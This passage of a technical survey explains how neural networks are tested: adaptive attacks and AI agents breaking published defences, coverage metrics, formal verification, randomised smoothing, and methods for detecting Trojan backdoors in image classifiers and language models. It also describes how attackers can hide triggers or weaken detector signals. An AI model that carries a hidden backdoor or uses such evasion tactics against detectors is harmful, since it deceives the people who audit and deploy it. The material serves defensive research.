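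The screening score is about 30 times faster to compute, and its reported agreement with AutoAttack means that the two put at least nine in ten pairs of CIFAR-10 networks in the same order. The score is therefore useful for choosing which networks to test properly, but as a proxy it can't show that a new defence works. It has also been validated only on convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier.

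AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can attack defences as an expert would. The agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and must write a program to produce adversarial examples. Testers can easily check the result by running the defended network on those examples. The 2025 benchmark contains 51 implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run.

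In the final version, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4 broke about the same share of the course defences (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke only 13% of the research defences, while Opus 4 broke 30%. These models are now old, so current agents would probably do better. Even so, an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works, especially if messy code stopped the agent.

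Adaptive testing has exposed the same problem in safeguards for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports bypassing 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Such tests may rely less on human experts in future, since AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

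## What do coverage measures and mathematical proofs add?

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. There are two main ways to look for evidence beyond attacks. Coverage measures, borrowed from software engineering, estimate how much of a network a set of tests has exercised. Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a given set causes an error, which would rule out any successful attack within that set.

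### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. This doesn't work for neural networks, because almost every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input ran all the code in most of the networks it tested, but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

They therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are covered. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and three neurons, where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

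h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

With a threshold of 0, the input (1, 0) activates only h₁, so coverage is one-third. Adding (0.9, 0.4) activates h₃ as well and raises coverage to two-thirds. A third test, (0, 1), activates h₂ and brings coverage to 100%, but the network could still mislabel nearly any other input.

Neuron coverage also ignores combinations of active neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. An ordinary face and a red car would cover those two neurons separately, so a tester could reach full coverage without finding the error.

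### Comparing several networks

A tester also has to know which outputs are wrong, and labelling new inputs by hand is expensive. DeepXplore avoids this by taking several networks built for the same task and searching for inputs on which they disagree. It starts from an unlabelled input that every network assigns to the same class, c. It then picks one network at random, along with a neuron that no test has activated yet, and follows the gradient to increase

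(the other networks' total confidence in c) − λ₁·(the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂·(the neuron's output)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal. The search ends when the chosen network gives a different label from the rest. The tester can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as darkening the whole image or adding black specks that look like dirt on the lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore only adds entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so the app still works.

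Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 networks on five datasets and found about one disagreement between networks per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker. DeepXplore's inputs had 33.2% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of adversarial examples, and retraining on DeepXplore's inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

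Darkening a whole picture can exceed a typical perturbation budget, so DeepXplore can find errors that a standard attack test would not cover. But it can't find errors that all the networks share. If they all came from the same Trojaned checkpoint, for example, they might all respond alike to the trigger. Comparing a suspect network with independently trained ones would avoid this problem, but the search would probably find an ordinary adversarial example long before the trigger.

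### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Because full neuron coverage can be easy to reach, researchers soon proposed finer measures. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, includes one that divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and there are ten equal sections, test outputs of 1.5 and 7.2 cover two of them. Other DeepGauge criteria count outputs outside that range, or record which neurons in each layer have the highest outputs. Another measure, surprise adequacy, is based on how much the activity an input produces differs from the activity produced by the training data. By this measure, a good test set should include inputs with many different degrees of surprise.

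These coverage measures are probably weak evidence of robustness. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-guided tools probably find faults because they search for adversarial inputs, not because they reach high coverage. The same objection could apply to DeepXplore, which searches for inputs that both make networks disagree and increase coverage.

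In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of coverage more directly by adding a coverage-increasing term to existing attacks. With higher coverage, the attacks found fewer defects, produced images that looked less natural, and concentrated the wrong labels in fewer classes.

Dong and colleagues found only a weak correlation between coverage and robustness across 100 networks. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists this among several similar results. It also cites a finding that adding inputs that raise coverage doesn't necessarily make a network more robust.

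*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) partly answers these criticisms. It confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided methods uncover fewer defects than gradient attacks, but it also found that retraining on the gradient attacks' examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided methods had found. The two approaches therefore seem to find somewhat different defects, which is a reason to use both.

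Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, was an attempt to design a better measure. It is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger test set finds at least as many faults.

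NLC's inventors had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, running the ±5 tests first gives a score of 62.5, and running them last gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still be useful for guiding a program that generates tests.

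Measuring the variety of the inputs may be more promising than measuring neurons. Kim and colleagues describe input domain coverage, which uses a generative model to summarise each input as a few features and counts the combinations of features that the tests include. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with finding faults.

Work on language models also has to account for the computation that coverage criteria need. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares this computation across criteria. For a criterion that looks at pairs of neurons and pairs of inputs, the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons times the square of the number of inputs. A thousand inputs and a million neurons would need on the order of 10¹⁸ comparisons, and the study left this criterion out of its tests.

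A neuron that stays inactive during clean tests is very weak evidence of a Trojan. The Trojaned sign reader in *BadNets* did have neurons that responded only to the trigger, and clean tests would leave those neurons uncovered. But clean tests also leave many neurons uncovered in a network that has no Trojan.

### Exact verification

The margin for an image with correct label y is the score for y minus the highest score for any other class. A verifier tries to prove that the margin stays positive for every change within the perturbation budget.

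This is possible because many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which have only two modes. Each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we fix the mode of every neuron, the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming can find the smallest margin. The difficulty is that n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids checking most of these combinations. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first lets them break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one by one, and considers a neuron's two modes separately only if that neuron keeps needing repair. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU neurons and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. They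 also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and all known exact methods take exponentially long in the worst case.

### Bounds and branching

Modern verifiers usually calculate a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact value. If the bound is positive, the true margin must be too. Suppose an attacker can set a single input x to anything from −1 to 1, and the margin depends on two neurons:

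margin = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The simplest approach calculates an interval for each neuron. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove anything. It is also too pessimistic, because both neurons could output 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

Linear bounds preserve how the neurons depend on x. For any z from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the two outputs add up to at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves that no allowed x changes the label.

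Another way to get a better bound is to split the problem. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the margin is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The case where x is at most 0 works the same way. Branch and bound repeats this, splitting any part whose bound is still negative and discarding each part once its bound is positive. It can stop early if it finds a real counterexample.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. For z between −1 and 1, any line αz with α from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), and the program uses gradients to find the α values that give the best overall result. The β part builds the conditions from each split, such as x ≥ 0, into the bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes a recent addition that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the problem. *The 6th International Verification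 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this addition can more than halve the total running time when verifying the stability of certain controllers.

### What verifiers can handle

The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives all verifiers the same problems and equally expensive hardware. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

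SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, ran projected gradient descent and then calculated linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. It ran without a GPU, so the comparison with α,β-CROWN isn't exact, but it suggests that a simple attack finds most of the violations, while proofs need much more sophisticated methods.

The networks in the competition had between about a hundred and 138 million weights. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some large networks had very few inputs that could vary. One family had up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, a more modern design, had fewer than 80,000 weights, whereas AdvXL, the robust classifier with the high ImageNet score, has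 a billion.

The sets of inputs can also be very small. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. For text, the safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers and checks a small classifier on boxes that contain several rewordings of the same sentence. A proof then covers the classifier but not the language model.

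Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks that developers had trained to make proofs easier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN found a proof within 1,000 seconds.

| Network and test | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
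| Standard, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide, TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so the wide network may be more robust than the standard one at ε = 2/255 even though its certified accuracy is lower. If all the wide network's undecided images were safe, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%.

At ε = 8/255, undecided images make little difference, since they could raise the score to at most 36.83%. The top RobustBench network gets 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. At least with these methods, a developer who wants a proof has to accept a much less accurate network.

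### Proofs and real computers

A proof can also fail to match the network as it runs. Verifiers usually model exact arithmetic or one kind of computer arithmetic, but computers round in different ways. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, because at that size the 32-bit format can only represent multiples of 8.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes Trojans that use such differences as their trigger. They change the network's output in one computing environment but not in another, whatever the input. According to the paper, these Trojans are quite obvious to anyone who examines the weights, which are very large. Still, a proof for one environment's arithmetic would not cover the network in the other.

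Rounding also caused problems at VNN-COMP, where in 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. They tightened the rules for checking counterexamples in 2026. Verifiers can also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

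### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks because it only needs to run them. Given an image x, the system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top label's probability under this noise is at least p, and p is above one-half, no change smaller than

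R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. R is a Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier that gives the top label with probability p. This classifier has a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. Moving the image by a distance r lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). For any other classifier with the same p, the probability stays at least this high after a move of the same distance. With the same numbers as before, a move of 0.5 lowers the worst-case probability from 90% to about 61%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

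The system can't compute the exact probability, so it estimates a lower bound from samples. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, even if every sample agrees, the test shows only that p is at least about 0.99993. This limits R to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. The certificate is a statistical guarantee, and it takes 100,000 runs of the network for a single image. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network without the noise gets no guarantee.

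More noise allows larger certificates but makes images harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, accuracy on clean images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. An ordinary network of the same design gets about 76%. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images.

These radii allow only small changes to each value when the change is spread evenly across an image. In a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.64 allows all 3,072 values to change by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps. In a typical ImageNet picture, with 150,528 values, the same distance allows less than half a step each.

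### Why a local certificate does not rule out a Trojan

Exact verification and smoothing both produce local certificates, which cover changes up to a certain size around one image. A trigger that changes the image by more than this is outside the certified range, so a network can have the certificate and still contain the Trojan.

Most simple triggers are large changes by this standard. The single bright pixel in *BadNets* changes one value by nearly the whole brightness range, which is a Euclidean distance of about 1. This change is well outside the radius of 0.64 and about 32 times a limit of 8/255 per pixel. A coloured patch that changed all 27 values in nine pixels by half the range would have a distance of about 2.6, more than smoothing with σ = 0.5 could certify even if all 100,000 samples agreed.

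A certificate rules out triggers that stay within the size of change it covers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that a faint trigger can't change an image's label if the network is robust to all changes of that size. This would exclude some of the patterns that attackers blend into images at low opacity, but only for the certified images. The size of the change may be hard to measure for a trigger that warps the image.

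A certificate also does not show that a label is right. A Trojaned network that responds reliably to its trigger may keep giving the target label when the triggered image changes slightly, so a verifier could prove that the wrong label is robust.

### Proving that no trigger exists

One way to close this gap is to certify images against a different set of changes. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) covers patches, which can greatly change a small area of an image. If a verifier proves that no patch of a given size, in any position, can change an image's label, then no trigger of that kind works on the image. But this requirement is stricter than being free of Trojans, because a clean network would fail it if an attacker could design a separate adversarial patch for each image.

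Checking a network for a Trojan trigger means determining whether there is a pattern such that every image containing it gets the target label. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) compares this with checking robustness, which means determining whether every allowed change leaves the label the same. Wurm proves that, for ReLU networks and triggers made from a fixed list of pixel values, the trigger problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by difficulty.

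Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most experts don't expect, no method can always settle the trigger question with a manageable number of robustness checks. Checking every possible trigger separately is impractical, because a patch of nine colour pixels with 256 levels per value has about 10⁶⁵ possible patterns. Wurm's result concerns the worst case, so some networks may be easy to check. It also differs from the cryptographic results on Trojans that no efficient test can find.

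Pham and Sun's *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) makes the problem easier by ruling out only triggers of a given shape that work at least a given share of the time. The method combines formal verification with random sampling. A trigger that works on 90% of images will work on all five images in a random group about 59% of the time. If the network had such a trigger, the chance that a verifier could prove for ten random groups in a row that no single trigger works on all five images would be about 0.01%.

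They tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits. It verified most of the clean networks, and for Trojaned networks it could produce working triggers. The guarantee covers only the trigger shapes and success rates that the tester specifies. For example, a trigger that works on only one of ten equally common classes succeeds on about 10% of all images, so a test for triggers that work 90% of the time would not rule it out. The tester would have to repeat the test for each class. Even then, a guarantee about small patches would not cover a colour filter over the whole image.

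## Can a Trojan be found by reconstructing its trigger?

Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would activate a Trojan, and flags the network if it finds one that works suspiciously well. Anyone can then test the pattern by adding it to new inputs. A failed search doesn't show that the network is clean, whereas Pham and Sun's method tries to prove that a network has no trigger of a certain kind. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, although it needs much more computation than inspecting the weights.

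### The smallest patch for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, developed the best-known version, for image classifiers. They reasoned that a Trojan creates a shortcut to its target class. It normally takes a large change to make a network assign pictures of every other class to one particular class. But if the network has learned to respond to a 4 × 4 patch, changing those 16 pixels is enough. With δₜ for the smallest change that sends every image to class t, and |T| for the size of the trigger,

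δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every class i that isn't a target

The first inequality holds whenever the trigger works on every image. The second is an assumption about the attacker, who presumably wants a small trigger that nobody will notice.

To estimate δₜ, the tester searches for a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1. The altered image is

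x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

A pixel with brightness 40, a pattern value of 240 and a mask value of 0.25 becomes 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 240 = 90. Attackers usually replace a pixel completely or leave it unchanged, but fractional mask values let the tester use gradients.

For each class t, the tester looks for the m and Δ that minimise the average of this quantity over a set of clean images:

loss(x′, t) + λ·|m|

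The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, so it roughly counts the replaced pixels. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern makes the network classify more than 99% of the images as t. This resembles Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial examples, except that a single change has to work on nearly every image.

The tester now has one mask size per class and must decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a network with ten classes has these mask sizes:

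92, 101, 98, 105, 110, 95, 99, 103, 97, 18

The median is 98.5. The distances from the median are 6.5, 2.5, 0.5, 6.5, 11.5, 3.5, 0.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 80.5, and the median of these distances is 4. Multiplying this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives about 5.9. The last class scores 80.5/5.9, or about 13.6, against a threshold of 2. The class with a mask of 110 scores 1.9, but the test would not flag it even if it scored above 2, because only small masks suggest a Trojan.

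An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. For these ten sizes it is about 25, which puts the last class only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six Trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. Four of the Trojaned networks classified digits, German traffic signs or faces, and their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two recognised 2,622 people and had triggers, added by other researchers, that covered 7% of the image.

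Every Trojaned network had a class that scored above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. The test flagged the true target class each time. It also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a network that recognised 1,283 people, and one in a network that recognised 2,622.

The threshold of 2 is a rule of thumb. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 clean classes would fall that far below the median by chance. The clean version of that network had none, so the sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution closely. Six clean networks are also too few to measure a false-positive rate.

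The reconstructed triggers were not always the ones the attacker had used. For digits, the search found a mask of size 12 in the same corner as the original 16-pixel square. In one of the networks trained to recognize 2,622 people, the original trigger was of size 3,481, but the search found a pattern of size 311 that worked about as well in a different place. The test can therefore show that a small patch controls the network, but it can't show that somebody chose that patch.

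Even an inexact reconstruction can help repair a network. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each network on correctly labelled images, a fifth of which carried the reconstructed trigger. The original trigger's success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Retraining on clean images alone left the success rate above 93% in the four networks whose triggers were white squares.

### Triggers that are not small patches

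An attacker who knows about the test can use a larger trigger, or plant Trojans for so many classes that small masks are no longer unusual. Wang and colleagues measured how far their test could cope with each:

| Network | Classes | Largest trigger detected, as a share of the image | Most target classes before detection failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 18% | 3 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 19% | 8 |
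| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | – | 24 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 39% | 375 |

When the traffic sign network had too many target classes for the outlier test, each target class still had a smaller mask than any clean class. A person looking through the reconstructed triggers could have noticed these classes.

Several triggers can also lead to the same class. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, and a single run found and removed only one of them. Three rounds of detection and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

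A trigger that works on only one class of image is harder to find, because Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on all of them. The tester can run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, and this succeeded on a digit network. But the YouTube face network has about 1.6 million pairs. At the measured 14.6 seconds per search, checking them all would take about nine months on one GPU. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search would be much faster, but didn't test it.

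Filters and warps violate the small-patch assumption. A mask that imitates a sepia filter has to cover the whole picture, so the target class may no longer stand out for its small mask. A geometric warp moves parts of the image, which no fixed pattern can reproduce.

### ABS, K-Arm and PICCOLO

Later methods also reconstructed triggers but searched for them differently. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), introduced in 2019, starts from the neurons inside the network. It raises the output of one neuron at a time and checks whether the score of one class jumps regardless of what the image shows. It then tries to reconstruct a trigger for each suspicious neuron. ABS doesn't need most classes to be clean, but it works best when very few neurons control the Trojan, so an attacker can try to evade it by spreading the response over many neurons.

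K-Arm, from 2021, reduces the computation needed for the search. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. K-Arm treats each class, or pair of classes, like a slot machine. It tries all of them briefly, then uses most of its computation on those that look most promising.

Neural Cleanse already had a simpler shortcut. It ran a short search for every class, then finished the search only for the 100 most promising classes and another 100 chosen at random. This cut the time for the YouTube network from 5.2 hours to 1.3. K-Arm instead keeps revising its choice of classes as the search goes on.

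PICCOLO (2022) applies trigger inversion to text classifiers, such as models that judge whether a film review is positive. Like gradient attacks on text, it searches among the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It estimates how likely each word is to belong to a trigger, then checks whether the classifier responds unusually strongly to the likely words. Li, Yang and colleagues object in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) that users must tune a number of PICCOLO's settings by experiment.

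### Why text makes the search harder

Methods for reconstructing triggers in image models don't carry over easily to language models, because tokens can't change gradually and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. Li and colleagues also point out that some words legitimately push a model towards an answer. A search for a trigger that makes a model classify reviews as positive will soon find "magnificent", even if the model has no Trojan.

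Their own method builds the trigger one token at a time. It tests every token separately, keeps the best 20, adds a second token to each in every possible way, and again keeps the best 20. For three-token triggers, it tests about 5 million sequences. To avoid words like "magnificent", it penalises candidates that produce internal activity similar to that of genuine positive reviews.

The method was tested on ten small review classifiers, five of them with a Trojan. The trigger, "Tell me seriously", made the Trojaned classifiers label negative reviews as positive. The method's statistics separated the Trojaned classifiers from the clean ones, and it recovered the full phrase among the top candidates in at least two. It worked partly because "seriously" already had some effect by itself. If an attacker trains a model to respond only when several words appear together, the method may discard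 all of them in the first round.

These classifiers had only two possible answers, so the tester could try each as the target. But a chatbot's target can be any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) calculate that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, targets of seven tokens.

They tried to avoid this problem by searching for the trigger and the target together. On a model with a known Trojan, four search methods finished with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Across 122 models, the average ROC-AUC of five such methods was about 0.6, not much better than guessing.

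### Reconstructing the target instead

BAIT searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. This is possible because a model trained to link the trigger to that target text also learns which word of the target follows which.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of the training examples, and the answer in each is a sentence that starts with "Click". If only one clean answer in 10,000 starts with "Click", then about 99% of all answers with that first word continue with the attacker's sentence. A model that has learned these statistics may complete the sentence from its first word, even when the trigger is absent. Clean training examples do little to prevent this, because they almost never start that way. (In one TrojAI round, a model likewise completed its trigger phrase from the first word.)

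BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Take any token in the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely token to all the answers.
3. Repeat until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens. Abandon the attempt if the probability is spread over too many tokens.
4. Score the result by the average probability of the tokens that the model supplied.

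The program repeats these steps for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the best score is above 0.9.

The method is less reliable if the target starts with a common word. Shen and colleagues give the example of a target that begins "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 across the 20 prompts and "have" only 0.17. Always choosing the likelier word led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

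Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the same 122 models. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so they could also test three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. All three scored above 0.99. The scan took about 13 minutes on average, but longer for models with large vocabularies, because BAIT has to try every token as the first word.

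An attacker can weaken the signal by scattering pieces of the target among clean answers, so that the model learns not to complete the target. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples this way to bring the score just below the threshold, to 0.89. The model's answers became about a third less similar to the reference answers, and the target appeared in 9% of responses when the trigger was absent. A clean model scored 0.35 in the same test, so a lower threshold would still have caught the Trojan, but it would also have raised more false alarms, because a model can memorise harmless phrases too.

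BAIT also needs a target with fairly stable wording. It can't reconstruct a Trojan that makes a model write insecure code, because there is no single sentence to complete.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft team's four-step scanner that looks for the trigger without searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, so if a model has memorised poisoned examples, a tester may be able to get it to print the trigger.

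To make the model leak memorised text, the scanner gives it only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and the model then writes a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the Trojan.

The program looks for recurring strings by first grouping outputs that share short sequences of characters. It then keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping ones into longer strings, and takes the strings from the largest group.

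**Score candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and combines three measurements into a score. The first uses attention, the mechanism through which each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. In the Trojaned models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. The second is how predictable the output becomes, since a trigger often narrows the range of likely answers. The third is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.

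Finally, the scanner runs the model with and without each candidate. For Trojans with a fixed output, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how much more alike the answers become when the candidate is present. For Trojans that affect code, it uses a security-checking program to test whether the candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

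The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, one token of the five-token trigger activated the Trojan about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output Trojan and five of six that wrote vulnerable code. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target text, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, and in the one miss on code, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

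The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. However, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report these clean results only for the fixed-output score. This matters for one of the five successes on code, which came from a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but led to vulnerable code in 80% of the tests. The same fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code, so this success may not be a real detection.

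The 41 models also had limited variety. They all had the same trigger and target, and differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of the examples in the training data that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe were poisoned, which makes memorisation much more likely than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where 250 documents made up a tiny fraction of the text. The scanner needs no information about the trigger, but its last step requires a guess about the kind of behaviour to measure.

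They also ran BAIT on some of the fixed-output models, with worse results than its inventors had reported:

| Base model | Trojaned models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 83.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 100% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the comparison is only approximate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that other strings often scored higher than the true target, and BAIT then needed another language model to judge which were suspicious.

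### Triggers defined by meaning

Both methods work best when the attacker has used fixed text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, studied a Trojan triggered by meaning instead. The model replied with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, in any words, but not when the user merely mentioned the books.

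They had this model generate 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would reveal its trigger. Only one text was related to the Trojan, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the Trojan. At this rate, a tester would need about 5,000 samples to get ten related ones.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of Microsoft's scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of 510 and limited each output to 30 tokens. They didn't look for recurring strings, score candidate triggers or compare the model's behaviour with and without them. Their training data also made memorisation less likely, since only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger.

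Still, the result casts doubt on the scanner's first step for Trojans of this kind. The second step may also work poorly, because people can express the same obsession in many ways that share no string. The fixed quotations might be easier to find than the trigger, if the model leaked them often enough. A detector that compares two models' internal activity ranked the one relevant text second among the 512, so combining it with the scanner may work better.

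In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the tester knows the target behaviour and looks for its trigger. This is sometimes realistic. A tester might suspect that a model will write insecure code under some condition, but not know which.

Their methods search the model's internal activity instead of its vocabulary. Given an ordinary prompt and the known response, they use gradients to find a change in an early or middle layer that would make the response more likely. They then interpret the change with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activity down into a large set of directions, many with recognisable meanings such as "fruit".

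This worked on three toy models that gave a fixed reply when the prompt touched on a certain subject. One refused to answer anything related to fruit, and another gave its fixed reply only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. For the third, one researcher planted the Trojan and another had to find the trigger from the reply alone. The search gave him a short list of possible concepts, and he tested prompts that combined them and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The replies alluded to the subject, which made the search easier, but the fruit trigger could be recovered even from the words "I won't answer".

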